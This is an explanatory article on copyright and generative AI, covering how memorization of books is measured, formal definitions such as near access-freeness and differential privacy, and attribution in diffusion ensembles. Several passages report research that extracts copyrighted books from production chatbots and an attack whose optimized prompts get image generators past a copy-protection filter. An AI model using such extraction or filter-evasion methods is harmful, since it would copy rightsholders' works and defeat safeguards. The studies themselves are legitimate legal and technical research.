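The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for Germany, but may not do so soon. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges not to answer the questions on training in the *Like Company* case, which concerns a chatbot's summary of a news article. He noted the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles. He also pointed out that the press publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, and that training a model is not such a use. He still discussed the trained model while arguing that training involves acts of reproduction, but cautioned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

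### Measuring how well a model knows a passage

Researchers can measure memorization without waiting for a lucky output. They take a passage from a book, often 100 tokens long, and give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt. They then read off the probability that the model gives to the token that really follows, add that token to the prompt and repeat. The **extraction probability** is the chance that the model would continue with exactly the right 50 tokens:

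p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.61, so the model will complete the passage correctly in most runs. At 0.9 per token, the product is only about 0.005, or once in 194 runs. A small drop in the probability of each token therefore greatly reduces the chance of producing the whole passage. Repeated requests can make up for much of this. At about 0.005 per run, 176 attempts would produce the passage at least once with a probability of about 60%.

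This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone has if the developer publishes the weights. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used it to test overlapping passages from whole books in more than a dozen models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. For 42% of the *Harry Potter* novel, it would complete a 50-token passage correctly at least half the time, which requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. Given only the opening of the first chapter, it could generate almost the entire book.

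The same model had memorized only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. One would expect this gap if retention depends on how often a text recurs in the training data, since many web pages quote *Harry Potter*. A court therefore cannot infer that a model has memorized one author's book from its recall of another's.

Commercial chatbots can retain books too. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly verbatim from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These percentages measure how much of the book was recovered, not the probability of extracting it. A low figure may mean that the model refused to continue, not that the book is absent from its weights.

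An exact-match test would stop counting ChatGPT's altered lyrics as a match at the first wrong word, although any fan would recognize the song. The test also compares output with individual training items, so it can miss a reproduction of something that no single item contains. Haviv and colleagues give the example of Super Mario, whom an image generator can draw in new poses and scenes without copying any particular picture. Copyright may still protect the character.

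### How much the prompt contributes

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under US copyright law. They say a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. On this definition, memorization happens during training, and a user who later obtains the text reveals something already in the model. They do not say whether such a copy infringes, which depends on defences such as fair use.

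OpenAI had blamed the user when *The New York Times* showed that ChatGPT could continue its articles, saying that the newspaper must have manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen supported OpenAI by joking that the newspaper should sue a toothpick company, because anyone who measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted its length into binary and then into English could find that day's lead article in it.

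In the toothpick case, however, someone looking for a particular article must specify where to look so precisely that the instructions contain as much information as the article, and any other toothpick would serve equally well. GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT little more than a title and received verses that were not in their question. A model that had never seen the songs could not have produced those verses from the same prompt.

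Haviv and colleagues offer a more serious objection. They accept that models contain information about their training data, and cite theoretical results showing that some learning problems cannot be solved unless models do. But they argue that information is not the same as a copy. Their example is an encrypted PDF whose key no one has. It contains the same information as the readable version, but is arguably not a copy of the document because no one can recover the document from it.

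The example separates mutual information from usable information. Anyone who knew the key could recover the document from the encrypted file, so if the key is 256 bits long, the file leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the document, whatever the document's length. For a long document, the mutual information between file and document is therefore almost complete, but the usable information is practically zero for a reader without the key.

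Haviv and colleagues add that people who extract a text from a model usually bring knowledge of their own. To recover passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, researchers prompted models with other passages from the novel. Haviv and colleagues compare this with experiments that reconstruct an image from a scan of the viewer's brain. The reconstruction software is trained on many natural images and fills in whatever the scan leaves unclear, so its success does not show that the brain contains a copy of the image. A PDF reader, by contrast, needs no prior knowledge of the document.

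The objection identifies a real gap in the evidence, but the gap is measurable. Suppose a researcher has two models that differ only in whether their training data included the work. Let x be the prompt and y the passage. The total gain in the passage's probability then splits into two parts:

log₂ [ p_with(y|x) / p_without(y) ] = log₂ [ p_without(y|x) / p_without(y) ] + log₂ [ p_with(y|x) / p_without(y|x) ]

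The first term on the right measures how much the prompt helps a model that never saw the work. The second measures how much training on the work contributes with the prompt held fixed, which is the counterfactual influence τ in bits.

The table applies this to three passages of 50 tokens, with invented average probabilities per token.

| Passage and prompt | Never saw the work, no prompt | Never saw the work, with prompt | Trained on the work, with prompt | Bits from the prompt | Bits from the work |
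|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive passage in a novel, prompted with the lines before it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 100 | 115 |
| A standard contract clause, prompted with its opening | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 108 | 4 |
| Any passage, prompted with its full text and a request to repeat it | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 215 | 0 |

In the last row, the model only repeats what the user has typed, so its output is not evidence of memorization. The contract clause is nearly as predictable for a model not trained on that contract, because thousands of other contracts use the same wording. For the novel, the prompt supplies almost half of the information, as Haviv and colleagues warn, but a model not trained on the novel would produce the passage about once in 10³⁵ runs. Training on the novel raises the probability to 0.61. The work can therefore be the decisive influence even when the prompt contributes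 a great deal.

Haviv and colleagues ask evaluators to check whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. Neither Munich case included a comparison with a model that had not been trained on the work. For the lyrics, the comparison would probably have changed little, because a title may give away a line of the chorus but not two verses. It would have been more informative in the Suno case, because many songs in a genre share chord sequences and turns of melody. The court's argument that words do not determine a tune is convincing for a complete melody, but less so for a short phrase in a formulaic style. A model trained on the genre but not the song could show how often the genre alone leads to the same notes.

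Such a model is hard to obtain. Retraining a large model without one song is expensive, and the developer would also have to find every cover version, live recording and transcription, because a single remaining copy could hide the song's influence. A cheaper option is to use a model that finished training before the work was published, but the two models will differ in many other ways. Formal bounds on reproduction use the same comparison and have the same problem.

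Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most German and international scholarship treats memorization as reproduction, though Leistner and Antoine disagree. Haviv and colleagues, who write mainly about US law, argue that courts should look for infringement in the outputs instead. They rely in part on American decisions that require a deliberate act by the person who makes a copy. In *Cablevision*, for example, subscribers made the copies when they chose programmes to record on a cable company's equipment.

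The Munich court refused to treat Suno's program as a recording device like a video recorder, and Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject that comparison. A video recorder copies any programme equally well, and everything in the copy comes from the broadcast the user selected. GEMA's staff selected a song by typing in its title and words, but they did not supply the tune.

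## Near access-freeness: copyright protection as a bound on probabilities

Vyas and colleagues define copyright protection by comparing a model with one that never saw the protected work, a comparison missing from both Munich cases. They call this definition **near access-freeness** because a model that meets it behaves almost as if it had never had access to the work. It is a dependence standard with a threshold, which allows a work to influence the output by at most a set number of bits.

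For every protected work C, somebody first chooses a safe model, safe_C, whose training data did not contain C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ] ≤ k

The left-hand side is the work's counterfactual influence on that output, in bits. Its largest value over all outputs is the maximum divergence between the two models. Rearranging gives

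p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y|x)

so no output can have more than 2ᵏ times its probability under the safe model. Adding this up over all the outputs in any set E shows that the same limit applies to the set as a whole: p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(E|x).

Now let E contain every output substantially similar to C. Suppose a model that never saw a certain novel would write something similar to one of its passages once in 10³⁵ runs. With k = 10, a near access-free model could do so at most about a thousand times as often, or once in 10³² runs.

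The proof works for any set of outputs, so it doesn't require a definition of similarity. But to find out whether the bound is small, someone must estimate how often the safe model would produce something similar, which requires deciding what counts as similar. Vyas and colleagues also leave people to choose k and define a single work. They would protect each artwork separately rather than an artist's whole output, because copyright does not cover style.

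### Two models and the smaller probability

Training a separate safe model for every work would be hopelessly expensive. Vyas and colleagues get by with two. They split the training data into two halves so that no work appears in both, and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. Whichever half contains a given work, the other model has never seen it and can serve as the safe one. For each possible output they take the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

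p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the smaller probabilities. Since the minimum is never larger than either q₁ or q₂, p never exceeds either of them by more than a factor of 1/Z, and k for that prompt is at most log₂(1/Z).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| q₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
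| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| p, after dividing by 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Here 1/Z is 2.5, so k = log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. Z also equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.6 here. If output 1 copies a work from the first half of the data, q₂ is the safe model for it. The combined model produces output 1 with probability 0.25, exactly 2.5 times the safe model's 0.1. The probability of output 2, on which the two models agree, rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

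With a real memorized text, the other model's probability would be extremely small rather than 0.1, so taking the minimum would usually leave the text with almost no probability. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, each model outputs its own memorized text half the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution. The combined model never outputs either text.

They also tested a variant that is easier to run. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data, then discards it and draws again if the output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under either half-data model. They added copies of two pictures to a set of small photographs until the copies made up about 2% of it, and set k to 500 bits. The filter discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed it matched either picture, when checked both by eye and by pixel distance.

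A budget of 500 bits may still give a useful bound, because an image in this set carries roughly 7,680 bits. The chance of a verbatim copy is then below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But a viewer would recognize many inexact copies too. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values. If the viewer accepts any of four neighbouring shades for each value, 2⁶¹⁴⁴ different files count as the same picture. If these are all about equally likely, the bound weakens to around 2⁻¹⁰³⁵. That is still negligible, but the bound weakens further if cropped or repainted versions also count as copies, and no calculation can determine how tolerant the viewer ought to be.

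The guarantee also fails if a work appears in both halves, since neither model is then safe. If up to m items contain the work, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part doesn't contain it, but someone has to find all of those items first.

### Budgets that exclude nothing

The most practical recent version, *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), avoids splitting the data. It pairs a strong model with a small one trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. Before each token, it mixes the two models' predictions, weighting the strong model as heavily as a budget allows. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, leaving more for later tokens.

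On excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one, with little loss of fluency. He et al. measure copying with six scores for overlap in words and text characters. The scores are a proxy for a reader's judgement, and a thorough paraphrase would score low on them.

The guarantee is weaker than the test results. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares the budget k with a passage's surprisal, the number of bits S for which the safe model's probability of writing the passage is 2⁻ˢ. If k is at least S, the bound 2ᵏ · 2⁻ˢ is at least 1 and excludes nothing. At the setting He and colleagues use, a 200-token response has a budget of about 866 bits, while the median surprisal of a 50-token extract from a protected book is about 231 bits. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the model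 recited the extract every time, and this was true of all 758 passages that Vijayavallabh tested.

Smaller budgets can mislead as well, because He and colleagues limit the average of the log ratio over outputs rather than its maximum. A model that copies a passage half the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model has an average of only about S/2, so a budget of about half the passage's surprisal allows this much copying.

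Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose budget does not grow with response length. The software draws n complete drafts from the safe model and serves the one that a scoring program scores highest. It can serve only text that the safe model has drawn, so no text becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the safe model. With 64 drafts, k is 6 bits, and the bound for the median extract is about 10⁻⁶⁸. But the strong model never runs, so the answers can be no better than the safe model's best draft. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's vetting had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

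### How differential privacy differs

Near access-freeness resembles an older idea from the study of confidential data. A training procedure T is **differentially private**, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, someone who inspects the finished model can hardly tell whether a given item was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

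Differential privacy constrains the model, whereas near access-freeness constrains only its outputs. Vyas and colleagues note that a network whose weights contained the entire training set could still satisfy their definition, as long as it never produced anything similar to a protected work. Such a network might still infringe under the Munich court's reasoning. Their construction also needs no added noise. It tolerates small leaks because copyright doesn't protect anything as short as a single bit, even though one bit can violate a patient's privacy by revealing a diagnosis.

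The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical program that ignores its training data and always produces the same, wholly original text. The program is perfectly private, but it can fail the test for near access-freeness because the safe models may be very unlikely to write that text. This would be a false attribution, since the program has copied nothing.

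### Lawful influence and copies of copies

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. Both definitions limit how much an output may depend on a protected work, but copyright law permits and even encourages a good deal of such dependence. The law leaves facts and ideas free to use, and it can excuse short quotations and parodies, such as the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman".

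The two-model construction shows a drawback of this: it can suppress facts as well as expression, because it applies the same calculation to both. Suppose a fact appears in a single news report, so only one of the two models was trained on it. The combined model takes its probability for the fact from the other model, and will usually suppress the fact just as it suppresses a memorized verse.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to fix this by choosing better safe models, such as one trained on a song to write only lawful parodies of it. The final model must stay close to every safe model at once, including the one for an unrelated novel. If that safe model was not trained on the song, it will assign the parody a very low probability, so the final model must also be very unlikely to produce it. To allow the parody, the developer would have to give every safe model the same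 lawful knowledge of the song, even though the parody has nothing in common with the novel.

The definitions can also miss copying. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could reproduce Goldsmith's original expression. Excluding the photograph from the training data therefore doesn't prevent copying. To build a model that is really safe for the photograph, somebody must recognize it in Warhol's portraits and remove them from the data.

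Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts these points but not the conclusion. Cohen doesn't expect a formula to replace copyright law, but thinks one could give a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement. That condition may be stricter than the law but must never be more lenient. Cohen also agrees with Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that the same text would have come from somewhere else. Near access-freeness can protect only by making similar outputs unlikely, and Cohen shows that it can fail to do so.

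### Copying within the bound

Cohen's first example, which builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke, is a training procedure that stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work; otherwise it behaves normally. Suppose the first half of the data contains Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and a user asks for rhyming advice on getting through life, in words that match the table. Simplified to three outputs, with the book as the first, the probabilities might be

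- q₁ = (1, 0, 0), because the first model looks the book up;
- q₂ = (0.001, 0.5, 0.499), because the second has never seen it;
- the smaller of the two = (0.001, 0, 0), so Z = 0.001 and p = (1, 0, 0).

The combined model recites the book every time. The theorem still holds, because k for this prompt is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, and the bound on the book's probability is 2¹⁰ × 0.001, which is more than 1. With a real book, k might be many thousands of bits. The failure comes from rescaling, because if the two models share almost no likely outputs, dividing by Z can restore the probability that taking the minimum removed.

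A network that has memorized a work may act like such a table, even though no developer would build one on purpose. Cohen cites an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a filter similar to the one Vyas and colleagues tested. Prompting with a target image's original caption produced an infringing image in 0.40% of attempts. Repeating the request and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%, and with specially optimized prompts the rate was 77.36%. Because the two filters differed somewhat, Cohen treats the result as strong evidence rather than proof.

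Requiring a single small k for all prompts does not prevent copying either, as Cohen's second example shows. The safe model ignores its prompt and returns ten random bits, so each string has probability 1/1024. The other model answers the prompt "1" with the first ten bits of its training data, "11" with the next ten, and so on. No string is more than 2¹⁰ times as likely as under the safe model, so k is 10. But a user who sends these prompts in order can recover a text of 8,000 bits, about a thousand characters, in 800 prompts. Copying is possible even when k is 0.1 bits, because the model can return the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and the user can repeat each question and take the majority answer.

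Anyone who read just one of these answers would see only a short string of digits. The recognizability standard does not detect the copying until somebody assembles the answers, and neither does the dependence standard if the investigator sets a separate threshold for each answer. Vijayavallabh's method at least lets the investigator add up the bits across responses. At 6 bits per response, 38 responses stay within the surprisal of the median extract.

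### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if a user who knows only the ideas of a work can almost always get the model to copy something from the training data, whatever those data are. Such a user cannot be at fault, so a good definition of protection has to exclude tainted procedures. The definition need not protect someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it.

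The proposed definition is named after clean-room reverse engineering, in which one team describes what a product does and another, which has never seen the product, builds a compatible one from the description. Cohen imagines the user of a model in a similar clean room. For a protected work C, the clean-room model is the one the same procedure would have produced from the training data without C or anything derived from it.

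A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work C, the probability that the user produces something substantially similar to C in the clean room is at most β, whatever the user already knows. Training is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model. The definition covers everything the user does, including asking many questions and editing the answers. George Harrison reproduced "He's So Fine" without a model, so he would not have counted as blameless.

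Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the training data are "golden", which means that at most one item derives from any protected work. The data may include the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. Removing a work then changes at most one item, so differential privacy limits the effect to a factor of e^ε. Adding up the risk over the N protected works from which the data derive gives

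κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the real risk can be about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who can accept a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's own illustration gives looser figures than the formula, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which might be low enough for the toast but not for the novel.

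The proof treats substantial similarity as a black box, which could stand for the view of a typical judge or jury. The people preparing the data can't treat it that way, because they must decide for every pair of items whether both derive from the same protected work. Cohen considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid the influence of works they know well, except that they seem to do so every day.

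Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays. The model's provider would compensate the copyright holder if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data.

### Testing for access and similarity

Users and rightsholders cannot directly verify a developer's claim about k, ε or κ. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, proposes definitions that outsiders can test. The definitions are modelled on what a US plaintiff must prove, and each takes the form of a game between a plaintiff and a developer.

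In the access game, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the items that share protected expression with the work. The plaintiff gets the model, the work and the rest of the training data, and has to determine whether those items were included. A developer might claim that no test that wrongly flags at most 1% of models trained without the items can detect more than 5% of models trained with them. In the similarity game, the plaintiff gets the model and some prior information about the work, such as a caption, and tries to reconstruct the work to within a set distance. A plaintiff who beats the claimed limits in either game refutes the developer's claim, but a failed attempt does not prove the claim.

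Saha and colleagues played both games with a language model and an image generator that they had fine-tuned on small datasets. Differentially private training made both kinds of attack much less successful but somewhat reduced quality. The filter based on near access-freeness made little difference. For the access game, the theorem limits the detection rate to e^ε times the false accusation rate, plus δ. With ε = 5 and a false accusation rate of 1%, this limit exceeds 100%, so the experiments show protection at that setting that the theorem does not guarantee.

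The filter did poorly partly because the test measures whether people can reconstruct training data from a model, which Vyas and colleagues never tried to prevent. Haviv and colleagues would also object that a successful reconstruction does not make the model a copy.

The access game also assumes that the plaintiff has the rest of the developer's training data, which few developers will hand over. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that existing tests for whether a text was in the training data lose much of their power if the developer trains on paraphrases. These tests are therefore weak evidence on their own.

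In the similarity game, people decide how to measure distance, how small it must be to count as similar, and how much the plaintiff may know in advance. A plaintiff who already has the full text can win without using the model. For images, Saha and colleagues used one measure that responds to subject matter and another designed to follow human perception. The first measure might rate two photographs of the same lighthouse as close even if the photographers worked independently.

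## Removing one artist from the training data of an image generator

Near access-freeness limits how far a protected work may raise the probability of an output. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, instead propose a yes-or-no test, under which an output infringes on a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data.

Liang and Lu want their test to cover imitations of style, which courts usually allow when they look for substantial similarity. Their example is a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The passage does not appear in the novel, but a model trained without McCarthy's work might have been unable to write it. The test can also clear an output that closely resembles an existing work, if the system could have produced it without learning from that work. Liang and Lu would add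 their test to the existing rules rather than replace them.

### Works on a line

Liang and Lu treat each work as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A **generator** g takes a corpus C of works and returns the set g(C) of everything the system can produce from it. It has to meet three conditions:

- It can reproduce every work in the corpus: C ⊆ g(C).
- Adding works never shrinks its range: if C ⊆ D, then g(C) ⊆ g(D).
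- Running it on its own output gives nothing new: g(g(C)) = g(C).

One generator of this kind can produce any blend of existing works. If the works differ in only one feature, it can produce any value of that feature between the lowest and the highest found in those works.

The **permissible set** contains whatever the generator could still produce after the loss of any single work:

p(C) = ⋂ g(C \ {c}), taken over every work c in C

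Suppose there are works at 1, 2, 3 and 9. The blending generator can produce anything in [1, 9]. The table shows what it can produce after each removal, first with these four works and then with a fifth at 8.5.

| Work removed | Works at 1, 2, 3, 9 | Works at 1, 2, 3, 8.5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 9] | [2, 9] |
| 2 | [1, 9] | [1, 9] |
| 3 | [1, 9] | [1, 9] |
| 8.5 | – | [1, 9] |
| 9 | [1, 3] | [1, 8.5] |
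| **Permissible (common to all rows)** | **[2, 3]** | **[2, 8.5]** |

With four works, only an eighth of the range is permissible, because everything above 3 depends on the work at 9 and everything below 2 depends on the work at 1. Adding the fifth work raises the permissible share to 81%.

Before anyone added the work at 8.5, the generator could have produced it only with the help of the work at 9, so it would have counted as an infringement. Once it is in the corpus, the generator can produce almost everything between 3 and 9 without the work at 9, whose author can then object only to outputs above 8.5. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the corpus enlarges the permissible set for any generator. An imitator can therefore take away most of the original author's claims.

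The model does not define when a system counts as able to generate something. A real generative model gives almost any output some probability, however tiny, so in a literal sense it can produce nearly anything with or without McCarthy in its training data. A court would have to set a threshold, as it would with near access-freeness. Liang and Lu also suggest a practical substitute for retraining: checking other companies' models that were never trained on the work. If those models produce similar outputs, the work was probably not essential.

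### Gradual progress and breakthroughs

Liang and Lu show that whether the permissible share approaches 100% as a corpus grows depends on how often somebody creates a work far from all existing ones. They model works as random draws from a distribution. If the distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme works are exponentially rare, and new works spread out in every direction, the share approaches 100% because almost any output can eventually be reached by several routes. With heavy tails, breakthroughs keep occurring, and each one creates a new region of outputs that can be reached only from it.

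The difference is easy to calculate in one dimension. If works are spread upwards from zero, the part of the range that depends on a single work is mainly the gap between the highest work and the second highest. If the heights follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has light tails, this gap averages 1 however many works there are. The average height of the highest work grows slowly with the size of the corpus and is about 14.4 for a million works, so the gap is then about 7% of the range. If the heights instead follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², there is a 1/4 probability that the highest work is at least twice as high as the next, so that at least half the range depends on one author. This probability is the same whether the corpus holds a hundred works or a billion.

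Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may be close to the light-tailed case, and avant-garde art and literary fiction to the heavy-tailed one, but they have no measurements of either. The studies they cite find heavy tails in revenue and citations, which measure success, and a bestseller may differ very little from its competitors. Liang and Lu also conjecture that authors would respond to such a rule by concentrating on unusual work, where claims last longest.

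### A generator with removable parts

Applying the test directly means retraining the system once for every work. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, published in *Nature Communications* in August, found a way to avoid this retraining for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct images corrupted with random noise. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each of many steps.

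Nobody can remove one image's contribution from an ordinary trained model, so Dai and Gifford train several diffusion models on different but overlapping parts of the data and average their predictions at every step, which they call a diffusion ensemble. To remove an artist, they switch off every model that trained on the artist's work and use the rest to regenerate the picture from the same noise and the same prompt, if there was one.

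The difficulty is to remove one artist without also removing others. Dai and Gifford solve it by giving each artist a different codeword, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per component. A component trains on the artist's work only if its digit is 1. All codewords have the same number of ones. With four components and two ones in each codeword, there is room for six artists:

| Artist | Codeword | Trains components |
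|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so every other artist keeps some influence. The same holds for any number of components. Another artist could disappear along with A only if all the ones in that artist's codeword were in the same positions as the ones in A's, and then the two codewords would be identical.

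An ensemble of n components can give up to "n choose n/2" artists their own codewords, and this number nearly doubles with each component added. The number of components therefore needs to grow only in proportion to log N for N artists, whereas retraining requires a new model for each artist. In an earlier version of the research, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), most ensembles had 22 components, enough for 705,432 separate removals.

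Switching off half the components also removes part of everybody else's influence, so a picture may change for reasons that have little to do with the artist. A large change is therefore hard to interpret, but a picture that barely changes is stronger evidence that it didn't depend much on the artist. On a standard measure that compares generated images with real ones, the ensembles' pictures scored about as well as those of single models trained on the same data, but they were noticeably blurrier when the training set was small.

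### How much one removal changes a picture

Dai and Gifford use "unit" for whatever they remove at one time, which can be an image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. For a generated image y, let yᵢ be the image the ensemble produces from the same noise without unit i. The **counterfactual radius** is the largest change that any single removal causes:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

One main measure of the distance d compares the images pixel by pixel. The other uses OpenCLIP, a neural network that places images with similar content close together. If the radius is small, the ensemble would have produced nearly the same picture whichever single unit was removed.

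The researchers trained 24 ensembles on sets of between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity faces and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call **attribution decay**. The relationship roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in training set size divides the radius by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles in the pixel-based radius and 59% in the content-based one.

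The pattern held for single images (16 ensembles), people (6) and artists (2). The evidence on artists is the most limited because it compares only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks. According to Dai and Gifford's earlier account, the two training sets also differ in content, with the smaller consisting of faces from museum art and the larger of many kinds of paintings.

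Dai and Gifford tested several other features of the experiments that might have produced the decay, and in every test the radius still fell as the training set grew.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Switching off components gives misleading results | 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, trained from scratch on 256 or 1,024 digits, with and without each digit |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger set | Removal of 1/96 of the data each time, from sets of 256 to 8,192 digits |
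| Small sets pass through training more often | The same number of passes over 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
| Prompts tie a picture to particular images | Text prompts for faces, and class labels for digits |

The second test is the most informative. Removing a ninety-sixth of the images meant removing about three from the set of 256 digits and about 85 from the set of 8,192. Removing 85 images from the larger set still changed the output less than removing three from the smaller one.

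A few generated images did not change at all when training data was removed. Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels, so that two images could be exactly identical. Of its 3,731 generated images, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that no removal altered any pixel. According to their earlier account, the training set had 59,984 digits in 190 random groups, so each removal took out about 316 digits. But each of the 20 components trained on only about a tenth of the data. This is consistent with using each group to train two components, since 20 components form exactly 190 pairs. If so, a removal switched off only two components, which is an easier test than in the other ensembles, where it switched off about half.

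The text-prompted ensembles generated faces, so none of the experiments tested prompts that ask for a picture in a named artist's style, the request that worries artists most. A model learns what an artist's name refers to from images with that name in the caption. If most of those images are the artist's own, removing them could have a far larger effect than the average radius suggests.

### When the nearest match is wrong

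The obvious way to trace a generated picture is to find the training image that most resembles it. Dai and Gifford also tested this method. After finding a picture's nearest match, they removed that image (or all works by its artist) from the training data, generated the picture again, and repeated the search with the removed image still among the candidates. If the search led to the same source, the model had evidently not needed that source to produce the likeness, so they counted the original attribution as false.

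For example, an ensemble trained on the 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data made the picture very different. The ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the picture almost the same.

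A nearest match may also change by accident, because any removal disturbs the picture a little. To allow for this, Dai and Gifford repeat the procedure with a random unit. Let p₁ be the probability that the nearest match stays the same when they remove the matched unit, and p₂ the probability that it stays the same when they remove an unrelated one. If false attributions and accidental changes are independent, p₁ is the probability of a false attribution multiplied by p₂, so the **false attribution rate** is

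FAR = p₁ / p₂

If the match survives its own removal in 60% of cases and an unrelated removal in 80%, the rate is 0.75.

Across the 24 ensembles, the rate was higher for larger training sets, for both pixel distance and content. In two further series of 62 ensembles, trained on growing sets of digits and of clothing, the rate rose almost without interruption. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing trade, reports that the rate climbs towards 1.0, and that with tens of thousands of training images the nearest match is almost never the real cause.

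Even in small training sets, an image's similarity to an output was a poor guide to how much the output depended on it. In one of their experiments with 384 training images, Dai and Gifford listed the eight images most similar to each output and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 outputs when they removed images by switching off components of the model, and for 283 when they retrained it instead. Chance would give about 159.

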